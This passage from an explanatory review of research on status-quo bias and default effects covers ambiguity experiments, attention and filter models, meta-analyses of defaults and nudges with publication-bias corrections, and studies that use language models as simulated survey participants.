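*The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* (Maltz and Romagnoli, 2015) examines a different kind of difficulty, not knowing the odds. Economists call this ambiguity, as opposed to risk, where people know the odds. The experimenters showed 143 students two bags of poker chips. One held 50 white and 50 black chips. The other stayed empty until the end, when the decimals of the Dow Jones index determined how many of its 100 chips would be white.

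In the version with a known status quo and an ambiguous alternative, students made 15 choices between a gamble on a bag with known odds, which paid $10 for a white chip and $4 for a black one, and various gambles on a bag with unknown odds. They then received a card saying they owned the known-odds gamble, and made the same choices again as decisions to keep it or switch. Other students faced the other combinations of known and unknown odds. The table shows how much more often students chose a gamble once they owned it, after adjusting for the prizes.

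| Odds of the gamble they owned | Odds of the alternative | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | +4 (not significant) |
| Known | Unknown | +12 |
| Unknown | Known | +10 |
| Unknown | Unknown | +1 (not significant) |

Status-quo bias appeared only when one of the two gambles was ambiguous and the other was not. In those two versions, students would give up the gamble they owned only for an alternative worth 5% to 6% more on average.

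Loss aversion doesn't predict this pattern, because switching gambles exposes people to a loss in all four versions. A theory in which people stay put whenever ambiguity prevents them from ranking the options doesn't predict it either, because it implies at least as much bias when both gambles are ambiguous as when only one is. Maltz and Romagnoli suggest that the bias depends on how dissimilar the options are. Two ambiguous gambles are hard to evaluate but easy to compare, because people lack the same information about both. A gamble with known odds is harder to compare with an ambiguous one because they are different kinds of gamble.

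This fits Chapman's finding, described earlier, that people readily trade an item for an identical one but not for a very different one. The statistical support is weaker than it looks from the table, because Maltz and Romagnoli tested each version against zero, not against the others. By a rough calculation from their figures, the mixed and matching versions differ by about two standard errors, which is only just significant.

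### A model of limited attention

Dean and colleagues explain their lottery result by limited attention, meaning that people always know about the option they have but notice only some of the others. They cite a 1984 study in which 72% of shoppers buying laundry detergent looked at only one package. In another experiment, Sen Geng recorded what people looked at on a screen and found that they were more likely to look at the default and looked at it for longer.

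A simplified model shows how failing to notice options can produce status-quo bias even when people have no attachment to the status quo. Its values are illustrative, not estimates. There are n options, and each is equally likely to be a given person's favorite. Everyone considers the status quo and notices each other option with probability q. People then choose their favorite of the options they have noticed.

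Someone who notices k of the other options keeps the status quo with probability 1/(k + 1). Averaging over the possible values of k gives:

P(status quo) = (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / (nq)

With two options and q = 0.5, people miss the rival half the time and keep what they have. The other half of the time, they see both and keep the status quo in half of those cases, which adds 25%. The total is 75%, which matches the formula's (1 − 0.25)/1 = 0.75.

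| Number of options | Status quo's share if q = 0.5 | Its share if people notice everything | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 4 | 47% | 25% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 10% | 5% | 2.0 |

As the number of options grows, the bias shrinks when measured in percentage points but rises toward 1/q, here 2, when measured as a ratio. The ratio also rose with more options in the 1988 questionnaire, but to match the questionnaire's average shares, q would have to fall from 0.8 with two options to about 0.63 with four.

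A fixed q can't explain why people in the lottery experiment went back to the status quo, because they would have been as likely to notice the good rival among 20 lotteries as when it was the only alternative. The model can produce choice overload only if each option gets less attention on a longer menu. Dean and colleagues build this in by assuming that people would also notice on a shorter menu anything they notice on a long one, but they don't assume the reverse. For example, if people look at only 13 of the 19 other lotteries, they miss the good one 32% of the time (6/19), which is about the minimum share who went back.

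The assumption also implies that someone who turns down an option on a short menu will not leave the status quo for that same option on a longer one. Only 4 of the 66 people violated this.

### Options that the status quo rules out

In a model that Yusufcan Masatlioglu and Efe Ok published in 2005, people notice every option but consider only those that are at least as good as the status quo on every attribute. They then choose their favorite among those.

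Suppose a person's current job scores 2 on pay and 2 on location. They can move to job X, which scores 3 on both, or job Y, which scores 6 on pay but 1 on location. Someone without a job would compare the totals and choose Y, which has 7 points to X's 6. The person who already has a job rejects Y because its location is worse than their current job's, and moves to X. The current job has changed the choice between X and Y, even though the person leaves it.

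The filter and limited attention can predict nearly the same share of people keeping the status quo, so counting how many keep it at different menu sizes would hardly tell the two apart. If the status quo is average and each alternative has an even chance of beating it on each of two attributes, an alternative beats it on both one time in four. Under the filter, 75% of people then keep the status quo when there is one alternative, and 0.75³ = 42% keep it when there are three. The attention model gave 75% and 47%.

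The filter and attention models make different predictions when options have more attributes. With four attributes instead of two, the filter model predicts that 94% of people keep the status quo when there is one alternative and 82% when there are three. In the attention model, extra attributes matter only if reading about them leaves less time for looking at other options. The models also differ when poor options are added. These change nothing under the filter model because nobody would choose them, so the filter alone can't explain why 18 poor lotteries made people return to the status quo.

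Limited attention alone does not explain the results of a second experiment, in which Dean and colleagues offered three lotteries: a sure $6, a mild gamble (an even chance of $4 or $9) and a riskier one (an 80% chance of $4 and a 20% chance of $20). With no status quo, 4 of 23 people (17%) chose the riskier gamble. When the mild gamble was the status quo, 16 of 32 (50%) did. If the status quo only attracted attention, it could have increased choices of the mild gamble but not of the riskier one.

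The filter explains the shift if people compare the best and worst prizes. Switching from the mild gamble to the sure $6 means giving up the chance of $9, so some people rule out the $6. The riskier gamble has a higher top prize and the same bottom prize, so they still consider it. The groups were small, but the difference is significant at the 2% level.

Dean and colleagues therefore combine the two models, so that people choose the best option they have noticed and the status quo does not rule out. The combined model has an odd consequence for menu design, which the researchers illustrate with health insurance. In their example, people have no insurance and would be best off with full coverage. They would move from nothing to a basic plan, and from a basic plan to full coverage, but not straight from nothing to full coverage. If a government offers both plans at once, they overlook the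 basic plan, reject the full one and stay uninsured. If it offers the basic plan first and the full plan a year later, they end up with full coverage. Nobody has tested this with real insurance.

In a model published in 2025, the filter itself causes choice overload because people compare options on more attributes as the menu gets longer. Each alternative is then more likely to fail at least one comparison. In the example above, if people compared two attributes when there was one alternative but four when there were three, the share keeping the status quo would rise from 75% to 82%.

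### Why the results conflict

Experiments on choice overload have had mixed results, like the three trials with doctors. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and co-authors pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero. Five years later, Alexander Chernev and co-authors found that choice overload was stronger when people had no clear preference beforehand, when the options were hard to compare, and when the task was demanding, for instance because time was short.

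A strong prior preference probably matters most. People who have one are less sensitive to a small pull toward the status quo, as the line-judging example shows, and they know what to look for on a long menu, so someone who wants a particular fund can find it among 200. Expertise may work the same way, by giving doctors a preference before they see the list. That could explain why Ontario physicians in 1995 and American physicians in 2024 reacted so differently to a second drug.

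Similarity between options can weaken or strengthen the bias. Dissimilarity seems to have kept students from switching between a known and an unknown gamble. But when two drugs are similar, a doctor has no obvious reason to prefer one, and a doctor who feels obliged to have a reason may prescribe neither. Whether people feel that obligation may depend on the stakes. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than unimportant ones, even when waiting cost them money and brought no benefit. This held whatever the options were, except when one was clearly the best.

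The evidence on time and effort is less consistent. Pilli and Nallur found that a demanding conversation had no detectable effect on status-quo bias, but their questions had only two options. An experiment that tested high and low mental load with menus of 2 and 20 options would show whether load matters more on a long menu.

Breaking a long menu into stages can help, depending on how the stages are arranged. In *Designing a Sequential Choice Architecture to Reduce Choice Overload*, Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2012) compared two arrangements. In the first, people chose a winner from each group of options and then chose among the winners. With 16 options, for example, they could choose from four groups of four and then from the four winners. This improved their choices. In the second, people carried their current favorite into each new group and compared it with the options there. This did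 not improve their choices, which the researchers attribute to status-quo bias, since each favorite became a status quo that the new options had to beat. The insurance example uses this second kind of sequence, and it works there only because the basic plan makes people willing to consider the full one. Where an early choice has no such effect, carrying it forward makes it harder for a better option to win.

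## What 58 default studies show together

In the cases so far, the effect of a default has ranged from 30 percentage points in the car-insurance experiment to 49 among new employees whose company enrolled them in its pension plan. To estimate the usual effect, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019), combined the results of 58 studies into one average, a method called meta-analysis.

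The researchers searched five academic databases and the abstracts of several conferences, and asked for papers on two mailing lists, until May 2017. They included only studies that compared an opt-out version of a choice with an opt-in version. This gave them 58 sets of results from 35 articles, covering 73,675 people. More than half of them, 41,952, were in a single experiment on green electricity in German households.

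Because of this rule, the average measures the full difference in participation between opt-out and opt-in defaults. It can't show how much of that difference comes from opt-out defaults raising participation and how much from opt-in defaults lowering it. In the organ donation experiment, only the forced-choice group made it possible to separate the two effects.

The researchers measured effects on yes-or-no choices with the arcsine formula behind Cohen's h. For amounts, such as a sum invested, they used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The pooled effect was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83. It was 0.63 when they accounted for the fact that results from the same article may be similar.

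If people are evenly divided about an option, an effect of 0.68 means that 67% choose it when it is the default and 33% when it is not. If only 10% would choose it under an opt-in rule, about 38% would have it under an opt-out rule. In the 38 sets of results with yes-or-no choices, the observed gap averaged 27 percentage points. The two best-known examples have larger effects than average, with an h of 0.86 for the organ donation experiment and 1.06 for automatic enrollment. The car-insurance experiment, at 0.63, is close to typical.

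### How much the results differ

The default significantly increased choice of the preselected option in 46 of the 58 sets of results, made no significant difference in ten, and significantly reduced it in two. One of the two reductions came from a study that asked parents about vaccinating their sons against the human papillomavirus, in which 52% agreed under the opt-out version, compared with 75% under the opt-in version (h = −0.48).

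Chance explains very little of this spread. A statistic called I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences between studies, was 98%. It was that high partly because some of the studies were huge, and the results of large studies vary less by chance, but it was still 93% without the studies of more than 1,000 people. Almost two-thirds of the variation was between studies in the same article, so even the same researchers often got very different results.

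The interval of 0.53 to 0.83 therefore describes only the average effect. A rough calculation from its width puts the standard deviation of the underlying effects at nearly 0.6. The effect of a new default would probably fall between about −0.5 and 1.8, which is also roughly the range of the published results.

The large variation in real effects also means that the average gives a big study only slightly more weight than a small one, because even a very precise result from one setting is weak evidence about the others. On the same rough figures, the smallest study, with 51 people, has about four-fifths of the weight of the German study, with 41,952, so unreliable small studies would make the average unreliable too.

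### Effort, advice and something to lose

Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for features that might explain the differences. They started with three reasons Isaac Dinner and co-authors had proposed in 2011 for why a default might work: leaving it takes effort (ease), it seems to be a recommendation (endorsement), and people feel they already have the option and would lose it by leaving (endowment).

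Hardly any of the original studies had measured these reasons, so two trained assistants judged how much each reason had probably contributed. They rated ease and endorsement from 0 to 2 and endowment as either 0 or 1. They agreed well on endowment but only moderately on the other two.

Each additional endorsement point was associated with an effect 0.32 larger, so a default that clearly looked like advice would have an effect 0.64 larger than one that didn't. Defaults with endowment had effects 0.31 larger than those without. Ease made almost no difference (−0.05).

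Defaults had much larger effects when people were buying a product or service, by 0.73 to 0.89 depending on the other variables in the analysis. They had smaller effects in environmental choices, by 0.47 to 0.60, though this difference was only borderline significant. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that people may hold weaker preferences about purchases than about the environment. Effects did not detectably differ between field and laboratory studies, between online and offline studies, between choices with and without real financial consequences, or by decade of publication.

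These comparisons are between studies that were not randomly assigned their features, so studies with a default that looked like advice may differ from the rest in ways that nobody coded. The analysis also used more than a dozen features to explain only 58 results. The findings for endorsement (p = .038) and endowment (p = .044) only just passed the usual threshold, and endowment missed it (p = .081) under a stricter method that allows for related results. Even with every feature included, I² was 92%, which means that much of the variation has causes the coding missed.

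The result for ease is the least informative because most studies made the default easy to leave, so they varied too little to reveal much about the effect of ease. Real defaults vary much more in how hard they are to leave. In Chile, people could at first opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later had to supply a notarized statement. The analysis can't show how a requirement like that changes the default effect.

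Experiments that change one of the three reasons at a time give better evidence. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite one from 2017 by David Tannenbaum and co-authors, who found that defaults work less well when people distrust whoever set them. But the Afghan savings experiment, which set defaults by lottery, showed that defaults can work even when people don't read them as advice. In *Defaults with Misaligned Incentives*, Ortmann, Ryvkin and colleagues (2021) also found that defaults could strongly influence purchases in an experimental insurance market where the firm knew more about the risks than its customers and could profit from that knowledge.

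### Two seconds to decide

The meta-analysis did not code how long people have to choose. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) tested its effect in four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults*. Participants earned an extra 10 cents for a short task and then chose whether to give it to a children's cancer charity. The default was to donate for some participants and to keep the money for the others.

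In the first experiment, 122 people took as long as they liked to decide whether to donate. The default made almost no difference overall, with 50% donating when that was the default and 48% when it was not. But when donating was the default, people who decided in under 1.6 seconds donated more, and those who took more than 3.9 seconds donated less. Speed may not have caused this, since people who don't care about 10 cents may both click quickly and leave the form as it is.

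In the other three experiments, White and colleagues randomly assigned people either two seconds or unlimited time. In the second experiment, the donations were imaginary. The fourth was preregistered and used a sample chosen to represent the US population. The last row of the table combines all their data, including pilot experiments.

| Experiment (people) | Donated, 2 seconds: donating the default | Donated, 2 seconds: keeping the default | Donated, no limit: donating the default | Donated, no limit: keeping the default |
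|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (119) | 73% | 31% | 50% | 57% |
| Third (222) | 86% | 32% | 74% | 57% |
| Fourth (637) | 86% | about 30% | 66% | 64% |
| All data (2,359) | 78% | 33% | 61% | 51% |

When people had two seconds to decide, the default moved donations by 45 percentage points in the combined data (h = 0.94). With no time limit, it moved them by 10 points (h = 0.20), an effect that was not significant in any of the three experiments on its own.

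The simplest explanation is that many people ran out of time. One of the two answers was already selected, and the page moved on after two seconds. In the third experiment, people with the time limit took 2.0 seconds on average, with hardly any variation, so most of them seem to have used all their time. If so, the computer recorded the default because they had not yet changed it. That counts as a default effect, but it doesn't show that hurried people prefer the default.

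The fourth experiment fits this explanation. Among people with two seconds, the default moved donations by 46 points for those who knew about the limit and by 65 for those who didn't. White and colleagues think that people who noticed the limit corrected for the default's influence. But people who didn't know about it also had no reason to hurry. In the third experiment, however, people with two seconds were about as likely as the others to say they had had enough time, which is odd if the page had cut most of them off.

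Longer time limits seem to matter less. White and colleagues found only two earlier tests of decision time, and neither showed any effect on defaults. In one, about light bulbs, quick deciders took about 20 seconds and slow ones a minute. In the other, about hotel amenities, both groups took about five minutes. White and colleagues argue that these times were too long to show an effect. If so, time pressure would affect defaults only in choices people make in a few seconds, such as tipping on a taxi's payment screen.

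White and colleagues also sorted ten earlier articles by how long the decision probably took. All three with short decisions had default effects, compared with two of the seven with long ones. But the durations were guesses, and one of the three "short" decisions was the organ donation question, which Johnson and Goldstein had asked people online without a two-second limit. Automatic enrollment is one of the two exceptions among the long decisions. Employees have months to opt out, but the default effect is among the largest on record, probably because they never have to answer. The donation experiments with unlimited time still required an answer before people could go on. Whether people reach the point of answering at all may matter more than how many seconds they have.

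Keeping people's minds busy doesn't have the same effect as cutting their decisions short. In an experiment published in 2020, it did not change how often they took the default, and Pilli and Nallur later found the same for the status quo. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, people's susceptibility to nudges depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether they decide automatically or deliberately.

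### Results that never reached print

Published studies may not be a fair sample of all the studies run, a problem called publication bias. Suppose a change has a true effect of h = 0.2, and many teams test it on two groups of 50 people. The standard error is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2, so a result is significant only if the measured h reaches about 0.39. If only significant results get published, the published average will be at least twice the true effect.

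The problem has caused a dispute about nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose and don't much alter the costs. Nudges include defaults, reminders, clearer labels and information about what other people do. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had the largest effect of the nine techniques they compared, at 0.62.

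Small studies in this collection tended to have larger effects than big ones, which is a common sign of publication bias. Recent papers also had smaller effects than older ones. Mertens and colleagues calculated that moderate bias would lower the average to 0.31 and severe bias would bring it close to zero, but they kept the unadjusted average as their main result.

*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the same data by averaging the results of several models of how publication bias might work. The average fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when only the most precise result from each study was used. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

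Maier and colleagues acknowledge that effects vary and that some nudges might work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticizes the corrections for assuming that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the middle of that curve is near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire. Yet 91% of the published results are positive, so the corrections imply that a great many negative results went unpublished. The published results would look much the same if most nudges had small effects, a few had large ones, and few studies were missing. The data alone can't show which explanation is right.

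Replication Index reports a different figure, an average of 0.37 for positive results after correction, with an interval of 0.14 to 0.60. This average doesn't show that nudges work overall, because if true effects were centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive half would still average 0.40. It is also of limited use to someone choosing a nudge, who doesn't know in advance whether the effect will be positive.

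In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on a research methods blog, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) object to averaging such different things at all. The largest effect in the collection, 3.08, comes from a study in which cafeteria customers ate more pasta when they were served bigger portions. The researcher who ran that study told Joe, Leif and Uri that it had nothing to do with nudging.

### What governments found

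DellaVigna and Linos (*RCTs to Scale*, 2020) avoided the problem of missing studies by getting the results of every trial run by two American "nudge units," teams that test behavioral ideas for government agencies. The 126 trials they analyzed covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In 26 comparable trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points.

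The typical academic trial had 484 people in each group and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. The typical government trial had about 10,000 in each group and could detect effects of 0.8 points. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academic trials with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of being written up and published. Correcting for this lowered the average effect in academic trials to 3.2 points. In the published version of their paper (2022), they attribute about 70% of the gap between the academic and government averages to selective publication, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges.

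The academic average also depends heavily on one study. In that study, telling shoppers that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same reportedly raised the share who chose organic from 25% to 76%. Data Colada calculates that leaving it out lowers the average from 8.7 to 6.4 points.

These figures exclude defaults, which DellaVigna and Linos left out of both the government and academic samples to keep the nudges comparable. This removed only one government trial. The figures therefore don't show that the 27-point effect from the default studies would shrink to a sixth of its size when governments use defaults.

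### Are defaults an exception?

The table shows the average effects before and after correction for publication bias. Where a range appears, the researchers used more than one method.

| Analysis | What it covers | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Defaults | 0.62 | No separate figure |
| Maier and colleagues | "Structure" nudges, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
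| Maier and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | All nudges | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.08 |

The only correction for missing studies that covers defaults alone raises the estimated effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues used a method called trim and fill, which fills gaps in the pattern of results with hypothetical studies. It added eight studies, all with large effects. A second test showed no tendency for small studies to have larger effects than big ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that researchers may not bother to report another success for an effect that everyone expects. Joe and colleagues suggest the same about defaults.

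Trim and fill is a crude method, and Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. But when Szaszi and colleagues applied it to the whole collection of nudges, it cut the average effect from 0.43 to 0.08. The default studies seem to have a different pattern from the other nudge studies.

The figures for "structure" nudges suggest the opposite. This group includes defaults as well as changes to the range of options and to their consequences, and Mertens and colleagues found no significant differences in effect between these techniques. If defaults resemble the rest of the group, their true average effect could be well under half of the uncorrected 0.68. The interval for the higher corrected figure, 0.23, runs from 0.00 to 0.49, which excludes 0.68 but allows a moderate effect. Maier and colleagues call the evidence on this group undecided.

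Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their general pessimism. This is not independent support, because they cite the 2019 meta-analysis for it and one of them, Daniel Goldstein, ran the organ donation experiment with Johnson. Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge* summarizes a meta-analysis of 78 nudges meant to reduce meat eating, in which changing the default, tried in 12 of them, was the only type of nudge that worked.

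Newer and larger collections of studies haven't settled the matter for defaults. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a combined analysis of 14 meta-analyses with more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people. The small positive average effect became indistinguishable from zero after correction, but that average again covers nudges of every kind, not just defaults.

Sample size gives another reason to think that publication bias matters less for defaults. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of h, a study needs about 2 × (2.8/h)² people in each group. For an effect of 0.68 that is 34 people, and for an effect of 0.2 it is 392. If default effects are usually large, even small studies will normally detect them, and few will go unpublished for lack of a significant result. This argument is partly circular, because it assumes the large effect that is in question. It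 is stronger for individual studies with big samples. The Afghan savings experiment had 949 employees, so its h of 0.82 is more than twelve standard errors from zero, too far for selective publication to explain.

Large default effects therefore exist, but it's still unclear how common they are. Researchers may choose to study defaults where they expect a striking result, and no statistical correction can remove that bias. White and colleagues' experiments with unlimited time, pilots included, are weak evidence of this, with an h of about 0.20 for a simple choice about 10 cents. Nudge units could provide a fairer sample because they record every trial whatever the result, but DellaVigna and Linos report that institutional constraints largely prevent the units from changing defaults.

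## Putting the questions to simulated participants

A full test of status-quo bias takes a lot of people. A question with ten options needs eleven versions, one neutral and one with each option as the status quo. At 200 people per version, a single question takes 2,200 people. This is one reason some researchers now put such questions to large language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. A simulated participant is a language model prompted to answer a study's questions as a human participant would.

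In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) argue that language models can stand in for people because they learn from text in which people describe how they bargain, what they buy and why they turned down a job, and in which social scientists report what they find out about people. Economists have long worked out what a rational person would do with a given budget and preferences, and Horton and colleagues propose using language models in much the same way. They see the results as closer to theory than to evidence, so researchers still have to check them against real people. But a simulated experiment takes minutes, costs very little and can help a researcher find out which wordings matter and how many people the real study will need.

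The same simulated participant can also answer every version of a question, because a language model keeps no memory between sessions. A person who answered the safety budget question four times, each time with a different current split, would soon notice what the researcher was changing.

### The safety budget with 24 personas

Horton and colleagues used this design with the safety budget question. They wrote twelve beliefs about the importance of car and highway safety and paired each with a car owner and with someone without a car, making 24 personas. Each persona chose among the same four splits as the students in 1988, in four versions of the question, each with a different split as the status quo. They ran the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, and a DeepSeek model, repeating the questions to collect about 1,400 answers per model.

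They analyzed the answers with a logit model, which gives every option a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(option) = e^(score of the option) / sum of e^(score) over all the options

score = b × (percentage spent on cars) + s × (1 for the status quo, 0 for the others)

The number s measures the strength of the status-quo bias. If the four options are otherwise equally attractive, the status quo scores s and the others score 0, so its share of choices is e^s / (e^s + 3). For GPT-4, s is 0.931, which gives 2.54 / 5.54 = 46%, compared with 25% if there were no bias.

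| | Status-quo coefficient (s) | Share as the status quo | Share as an alternative | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.931 | 46% | 18% | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.911 | 45% | 18% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.762 | 42% | 19% | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.703 | 40% | 20% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.316 | 31% | 23% | 0.19 |
| People, by the 1988 equations | | 38% | 21% | 0.40 |

The 1988 equations average over six questions, and people showed more bias on this question than the average. When Xiao and colleagues repeated the question in 2021, h was at least 0.44 for every split. So four of the five models are close to people, and GPT-4o shows much less bias.

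The comparison is rough because the design has no neutral version, in which no split is marked as current. Without one, it can't separate how much a split gains when it has the label from how much it loses when another split has it. It also can't show whether the four splits are equally attractive without the label. People prefer the even split when nothing is marked as current, and the models may too. The logit model can't represent a preference for the middle option, because it gives each extra percentage point for cars the same weight.

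A bigger problem is that the researchers decided what the personas believe. A persona that cares only about car safety will choose the largest car budget whatever the current split is, while one with no strong view may follow the label. The coefficient would be larger if more personas had no strong view. The fitted model gave the chosen option a typical probability of only 27%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so most of the differences between answers came from something other than the label, probably the beliefs.

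The standard errors of about 0.055 are the size one would expect from 1,400 independent answers per model. But those answers came from only 24 personas, and repeated answers from one persona resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. This makes the smaller differences between models less certain but doesn't cast doubt on the coefficients near 0.9.

Horton and colleagues also tried a score that falls as an option gets further from the current split, which is what anchoring on that split would predict. GPT-4's odds of choosing a split 40 points away from the current one were about a fifth of its odds of choosing the current one. This version fitted slightly worse than the simple label, so the answers don't show whether anchoring plays a part. Horton advises Anthropic, and all three researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs such simulations.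 They have published the code, so others can rerun the experiment on any model.

### Predicting 1,100 people one at a time

In a harder test, Pilli and Nallur had a language model answer as real participants. They had already asked 1,100 people about the budget, the investments or the jobs through a chatbot. For each person, they gave the model the person's age, sex, nationality, employment status and similar details, along with the transcript of the conversation up to the question.

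They used three prompts. The first was only "You are a participant in a research study." The second asked for answers as natural as those in everyday life. The third told the model to be highly susceptible to biases, including status-quo bias, and encouraged irrational judgments. The table gives Cohen's h for people and for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The first figure in each cell is for the easy conversation and the second for the demanding one.

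| Question | People | Minimal prompt | "Natural" prompt | "Be biased" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | 0.78 / 0.79 | 1.50 / 0.89 | 0.99 / 0.60 | 2.78 / 2.78 |
| Investments | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.15 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 2.77 / 2.76 |
| College jobs | 0.46 / 0.58 | 2.78 / 2.77 | 2.78 / 2.77 | 2.19 / 2.63 |

With the first two prompts, GPT-4.1 showed bias on the budget and the jobs and almost none on the investments, as people did. Pilli and Nallur count this as a match, but on the jobs its h was about five times the human figure. The largest possible h is 3.14, when everyone in one group chooses an option and nobody in the other does. With groups of this size, and the usual small correction for shares of 0% and 100%, such complete separation gives 2.78. GPT-4.1's h on the jobs therefore means that every simulated participant kept whichever job the question gave them. When the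 prompt asked for bias, the same thing happened with the investments, where people had shown almost none.

The published counts and effect sizes are enough to work out how many people and simulated participants kept the current option. The figures below are for the minimal prompt and combine the two conversations. As with the mug and chocolate swaps, the two percentages for each question would add up to about 100% if the label had no effect.

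| Current option | People who kept it | Simulated participants who kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget: even split | 85% | 100% |
| Budget: 60 to 40 | 51% | 39% |
| Jobs: prestigious college | 71% | 100% |
| Jobs: low-prestige college | 55% | 100% |
| Investments: moderate risk | 77% | 100% |
| Investments: high risk | 22% | 1% |

The sums are 136%, 126% and 99% for people, and 139%, 200% and 101% for GPT-4.1. By this measure, the model reproduced the bias on the budget question almost exactly, although it got the separate shares wrong. It showed no bias on the investments because nearly all its simulated participants chose the moderate-risk company.

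*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) describes the same 1,100 people, with the same preregistration, dataset and effect sizes, so it adds no independent evidence. It also leaves out the framing questions. One of its tables seems to have some counts under the wrong option. It lists 86 of the 110 people with high-risk shares as keeping them, which would be a very strong bias, but the reported effect size (h less than 0.1) fits only if those 86 moved to the other company.

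### One guess for everybody

GPT-4.1 predicted individual answers no better than a simple rule that guesses the same answer for everyone. With the full transcript, the model was right 72% of the time on the budget question and 76% on the investments. Guessing the even split for everyone would have been right for 273 of 377 people (72%), and guessing the moderate-risk company would have been right for 249 of 327 (76%). On the jobs, the model was right 53% of the time, while guessing the prestigious college for everyone would have been right 59% of the time.

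Under the first two prompts, GPT-4.1 matched the overall pattern of human biases just as well without the personal details. Replacing people's side of the conversation with random text hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions. Pilli and Nallur conclude that the models had learned what people tend to do but could not predict what a particular person would do, perhaps because yes-or-no answers about pop music contain few clues.

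The researchers found that GPT-5 matched people less well than the older GPT-4.1. Their two studies had six questions, each with two conversations, which gave twelve cases for comparing a model with people on whether a bias was present. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.1 agreed with people in nine cases and GPT-5 in four. With the prompt that asked for bias, GPT-4.1 agreed in seven and GPT-5 in eight. People showed a bias in six of the twelve cases. Coin flips would agree with them about six times on average, and nine or more times about 7% of the time, so the ranking of the two models is not very secure.

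With the minimal prompt, GPT-5 showed none of the status-quo bias that people had shown on the budget and the jobs. In the experiment with 24 personas, GPT-4o also showed less bias than GPT-4, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed less than 3.5. Horton and colleagues similarly found that, with gambles, the more capable models mostly gave the mathematically correct value unless the prompt said they were very bad at math. As models get better at reasoning, they may become worse stand-ins for people who don't reason that way, though these comparisons are too few to establish a trend. Horton and colleagues expect their results to become outdated quickly, as did their first results, obtained with GPT-3 in 2023.

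### Why uniform answers distort the effect

GPT-4.1 so often gave everyone the same answer partly because of a setting called temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary at random. Pilli and Nallur set it to zero, so answers could differ only when the personal details or the transcript differed. But Horton and colleagues also got uniform answers with the temperature set to 1. They asked simulated participants with different political views whether a shop may raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. In about half of the combinations of political view and price, all 100 answers were the same.

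Cohen's h is misleading when participants answer uniformly. Suppose people's preferences between the two jobs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average person prefers the prestigious job by 0.22, and holding a job adds 0.30 to its appeal. Then 70% choose the prestigious job if they hold it (0.22 + 0.30 = 0.52) and 47% if they hold the other one (0.22 − 0.30 = −0.08), so h is 0.47, about the size that Pilli and Nallur found in people. Now suppose simulated participants have the same average preference, and holding a job still adds 0.30, but the standard deviation is 0.1. Then 100% choose the prestigious job if they hold it and 21% if they hold the other one, so h is 2.2.

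The status quo has the same pull in both cases. An h of 2.8 for GPT-4.1 therefore proves only that too few simulated participants had strong preferences of their own, not that the pull is five times as strong. Similarly, the lack of bias on the investments could mean that there was a pull but it was too weak to change anyone's choice.

Horton and colleagues partly remedy this by building the variety in. In games where one player divides money between two, models without personas matched people poorly. The researchers therefore wrote three personas, one who cared only about the total, one only about equality and one only about their own share, and looked for the mix that best reproduced people's choices. For GPT-4o, the best mix was 37% total, 10% equality and 53% own share. In different games not used in the fitting, the mixtures cut the average squared error across the models from 0.182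 to 0.094.

No one has yet reported doing this for the status-quo questions in either study, and it has to start from human answers. How much money simulation can save also depends on human answers. Researchers can combine a small group of people with a large simulated sample, using the people's answers to measure and correct the model's errors. This makes the estimate more precise only if the model's answers vary with people's answers, so a model that predicts the even split for everyone doesn't help.

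### Have the models read the answers?

The models' training data almost certainly includes texts that discuss the 1988 questions, which have been public for decades, and may well include the results from 1988 and 2021. It can't include the answers people gave in the chatbot study in 2025, because Pilli and Nallur give September 2024 as the training cutoff. They accept that their models may have been matching familiar patterns without reproducing any of the mental processes behind the bias.

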